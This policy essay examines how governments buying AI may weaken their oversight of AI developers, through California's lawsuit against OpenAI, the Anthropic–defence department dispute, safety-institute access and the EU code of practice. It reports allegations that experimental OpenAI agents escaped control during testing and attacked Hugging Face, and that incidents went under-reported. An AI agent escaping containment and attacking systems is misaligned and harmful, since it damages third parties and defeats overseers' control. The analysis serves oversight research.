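This can happen even if the official has never met a vendor. She may copy the requirement from another tender, or include it because ISO/IEC 27001, a similar certificate for information security, is already common in software contracts. A vendor that had helped write the required standard would still benefit. On the ladder, helping to write the standard counts as participation, and a tender that requires it shows at most a match.

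Nobody seems to have counted how many public tenders require ISO/IEC 42001. A researcher could search the EU's tender database for the standard, then compare how many bids those tenders attracted with the number for similar tenders without the requirement. If certified firms faced much less competition, the researcher could then find out who suggested the requirement.

Buyers can keep most of the benefit while restricting competition less. They can award points for the certificate instead of requiring it, or let the winner earn it within a year of signing. They can also ask every bidder to run its product on a sample of the buyer's own cases, which would provide evidence about the product that a management certificate lacks.

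## What buying from AI developers means for overseeing advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models and agents. A government's roles as customer and regulator can conflict most seriously over these systems, because they can help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Some critics fear that buying them will weaken governments' oversight of them, even if no company asks for leniency.

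### The argument from dependence

The argument has four steps:

1. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI.
2. Governments come to depend on these companies' products.
3. Acting against a supplier then costs more, because it might withdraw its product, raise its price or stop cooperating.
4. Officials therefore act less often or settle for less.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees an advantage in having few developers, because a state can watch them without hiring many more staff. He also lists safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as giving the government a model to test before release. However, having few developers also makes them hard to replace.

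The second step applies more to some products than to others. A federal office can swap one chatbot for another fairly cheaply, as the OneGov deals showed, but replacing a model inside an intelligence system takes months.

A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows how the third step might lead to the fourth. Suppose an authority acts when the harm it would prevent (*H*) exceeds the cost of enforcement (*E*) plus the expected cost of losing the supplier. That expected cost is the loss (*L*) multiplied by the probability that the supplier leaves (*p*). Since the loss may fall mostly on other offices, *w* is the share of it that the authority takes into account:

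*H* > *E* + *w* × *p* × *L*

Let *H* be 100, *E* 30, *L* 200 and *p* 0.5. An authority that bears the whole loss (*w* = 1) faces a cost of 130 and does nothing. One that bears a fifth of it (*w* = 0.2) faces a cost of 50 and acts.

Dependence can also raise *H*, because a government that processes tax returns with one company's agents suffers more when those agents fail and so has more reason to inspect them. Whether dependence weakens oversight is therefore an empirical question, and the available evidence is skewed. Offices announce the lawsuits they file but rarely record the investigations they decide not to open, so the known cases probably make these offices look more willing to act than they are.

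### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

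Bonta wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it is isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

Three days after the suit, UC announced its systemwide purchase of ChatGPT. Under this deal and Cal State's contract, the state's public universities will pay OpenAI about $14 million a year. The UC deal also includes OpenAI's training courses and help for university career centres, according to the Daily Bruin. Dependence on OpenAI may have made the state more reluctant to sue, but it did not prevent the suit.

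Separate offices explain most of this. California's voters elect Attorney General Bonta directly, and he does not run the universities. The state constitution gives UC's Regents wide autonomy, and UC's Office of the President handled the purchase. Bonta would therefore have lost almost nothing if UC had lost ChatGPT, which makes *w* close to zero. The probability of losing it was also low, because OpenAI could change how it tests experimental agents and still sell chatbots to students.

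The separation also let UC buy without answering the attorney general's concerns. Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and a subpoena on 1 October, seven weeks before UC announced the deal. UC's stated reasons for the deal don't mention how OpenAI tests its models. UC might reasonably have decided that a one-year chatbot licence is much less risky than an experimental hacking agent. But the suit was relevant to the purchase, because UC relies on OpenAI's promises about student data and the state accuses the company of breaking promises about safety. A short published assessment would show whether administrators considered the suit.

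States can also fear losing a company for reasons unrelated to their own purchases. In October 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The concessions he announced included safety commitments and a promise that the company would stay in California, where it employs thousands of people, so he evidently valued keeping it there. A year later he sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business.

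Lack of information seems to have been a bigger obstacle than reluctance. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give details of all of them, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and the developer has the best records of what its agents did.

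### The defence department and Anthropic

The US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, put pressure on its vendor Anthropic in their dispute. The fullest official account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the US defence department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

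That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military decisions that belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint.

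| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3–4 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk and notifies it |
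| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic in San Francisco |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two courts ruled differently partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin ruled on a law that covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging a national security system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no evidence that it would sabotage its models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin also said the department could choose another vendor.

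The Washington court ruled on a 2018 supply-chain law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation reasonable because Anthropic's restrictions might compromise military operations, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

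The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of sensitive military purchases, but Judge Lin has blocked the wider bans.

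Those bans went well beyond what government lawyers later defended. The lawyers told the San Francisco court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

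The government depended on Claude to some degree. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. His department gave itself 180 days to remove the product. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Lin took the continued talks as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The talks also fit the second step of the dependence argument, because officials found this supplier hard to give up.

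The US government's dependence on Anthropic did not stop it from imposing some of the harshest sanctions it has used against an American AI company. But the dispute was about limits on the government's own use of the models. A government might punish a supplier that restricts it and still be lenient with one that tests its models carelessly, so the case is weak evidence about the fourth step.

Having several suppliers made Hegseth's department less dependent on any one of them, but it also let the department turn away from the vendor with the stricter terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic.

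Whether that was a good outcome depends on who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, a company or an elected government. GSA's draft AI clause raised the same question. Laws can take years to catch up with new methods of surveillance, and until then a contract may be the only restriction. Anthropic's contract was weak in practice because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the terms technically. Congress could settle the question for every vendor by writing the limits into law.

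Anthropic had commercial reasons for its position besides those it gave, since a reputation for caution sets it apart from its rivals. Other vendors had an interest in the result. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting the company, employees of OpenAI and Google filed one on their own behalf, and Ball joined another. Lin's findings that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it rest largely on the company's own statements, which the government did not rebut.

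### How government institutes get access to models

Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Neither was set up as a regulator. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but testing an unreleased model, or one without its usual safety filters, normally requires the developer's cooperation.

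In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The companies signed voluntarily, and the British memoranda are not legally binding.

The memorandum with OpenAI covers both sharing technical information with the institute and using the company's AI in public services. One British department is responsible for both the institute and the digital service that works with Anthropic's engineers on the government website's assistant. This puts a buyer and an evaluator of AI under one minister, though nobody has shown that it has made any test less strict.

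Companies have not always given access when governments expected it. In April 2024, five months after the companies had agreed at a summit in Britain to testing, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. In 2025 Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, which the company denied.

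The institutes decide what to publish, within limits. The British one announced in 2024 that it would publish some results, withhold proprietary or sensitive information and not declare any model safe. The two institutes jointly published tests of a Claude model and of OpenAI's o1 at the end of that year. In September 2025 CAISI published a very critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI did not need permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. The US government also had political reasons to criticise a Chinese rival, which complicates the comparison with the earlier tests, but an evaluator that already has a model does not have to worry about losing access to it.

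Taxpayers fund the testing, while developers provide the access and the staff who support it. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Some developers have also contributed to the institute's other work. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, for example, supported the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in July 2025. Their support is a weak reason to doubt the institute's tests, because the money goes to other people's research.

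The dependence argument applies more strongly to these institutes than to California's attorney general, because an institute would bear nearly the whole loss if a developer withdrew early access, so *w* is close to 1. A researcher could look for an effect by checking whether the institutes publish less, or later, about models whose developers can withdraw access than about models anyone can download.

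### The EU's code of practice

EU law requires AI providers to give regulators access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Unlike the harmonised standards that JTC 21 writes, the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

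Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access, since civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code would bind the providers who signed it, and that they knew best what was technically possible.

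Some changes between drafts of the code matched what companies wanted. The first draft, in November 2024, required providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Some safety specialists also preferred a short list of the gravest risks, so the match doesn't show that companies caused the changes. To establish that, a researcher would need the participants' comments and the experts' reasons.

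More than 20 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the providers did not simply write their own rules. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove compliance in another way.

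The code is stricter than the voluntary agreements. Providers of the most powerful models must normally use independent outside evaluators, although they choose and pay the evaluators themselves. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether they must report an attack by an experimental model, like the one on Hugging Face, may depend on how closely the model is related to one already on the EU market.

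### Purchasing power as a form of oversight

Large buyers can also use their contracts to make AI safer. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) count procurement among four market mechanisms that can govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and investors' checks. Buyers' caution can change what vendors offer. The researchers note that worry about risk deters many organisations from using AI, and that some providers have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep up sales.

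A vendor might agree to testing because it can charge a cautious buyer more when the product's return is less uncertain. One formula values an uncertain investment at its expected return minus λ × σ, where σ measures how uncertain the return is and λ how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. If the expected return is 100, σ is 80 and λ is 0.5, the product is worth 60 to the buyer. If published tests cut σ to 40, it is worth 80.

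A vendor that expects bad test results has less reason to publish them. If testing would lower its expected return enough, the vendor does better by staying silent. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the same tests from every bidder.

The defence department already makes independent testing a condition of use. Before approving each new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises them. The department does not publish the results, so other buyers and the public learn little from them.

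Facial recognition offers a more public example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' algorithms for free and publishes the results by name. Companies enter partly because police forces and border agencies consult the rankings. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, NIST found that many wrongly matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times more often than people from others. Few vendors would have published those figures themselves. But entry was voluntary, and Amazon, which was then selling facial recognition to police, had not submitted its system.

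This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that a dominant buyer in some industries can make its suppliers get certified, but that buyers of AI have less of this power because customers are spread across every sector. UC's $1.2 million a year, for example, would hardly persuade OpenAI to change how it trains models. The US government has far more leverage, but mostly through its contractors. Anthropic told the court that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its own defence agreement.

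Buyers also care most about harm to themselves. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that their formula leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it, and they do not think markets alone can protect society. For example, OpenAI reported that the attack on Hugging Face had no effect on its own customers' data or services, so a customer comparing chatbots had little commercial reason to care. A regulator or a buyer with a public duty has to supply that reason.

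### Which safeguards follow

**Separating buyers from overseers.** An office that does not use a product loses little by investigating its maker, which is why California's arrangement worked. In a similar EU case, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, found in March 2024 that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the law and ordered changes. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, but the Commission still changed its contract and settings, and the Supervisor closed the matter in July 2025. A unit inside the Commission could hardly have resisted both its employer and the vendor.

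Separate offices still need to share information. An overseer could notify public buyers when it opens an investigation of a vendor, and a buyer that still chooses that vendor could record why. Britain could also move its institute out of the department that signs agreements with developers, though the institute might then lose influence over ministers.

**Keeping several suppliers.** In the illustration above, a usable second supplier might reduce the loss from 200 to 80. An authority that bore all of that loss would then face a cost of 70 and would act. A second supplier helps only if the government can switch to it, so agencies need to practise switching before a dispute starts. Two products may also rely on the same cloud provider or underlying model. Competition between vendors can erode safety limits, as may have happened in the defence dispute. To prevent this, a government can set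 the limits itself and apply them to all bidders.

Governments that employ independent technical staff can find faults themselves, so they depend less on a developer's account and can investigate more cheaply. These staff need computing power, salaries somewhat competitive with those at AI companies, and legal rights to test models and see incident records. Many of the most experienced candidates come from developers and may want to return, so governments also need rules about former employers and later jobs.

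A legal right to access models matters most for the institutes, because even good staff cannot test a model they do not have. A 2025 California law took a step in this direction by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Britain and the United States could write their existing access agreements into law, with a deadline for supplying each model and a right to publish test results after removing dangerous details. Developers that already cooperate would lose little, and their rivals could no longer gain time by refusing access.
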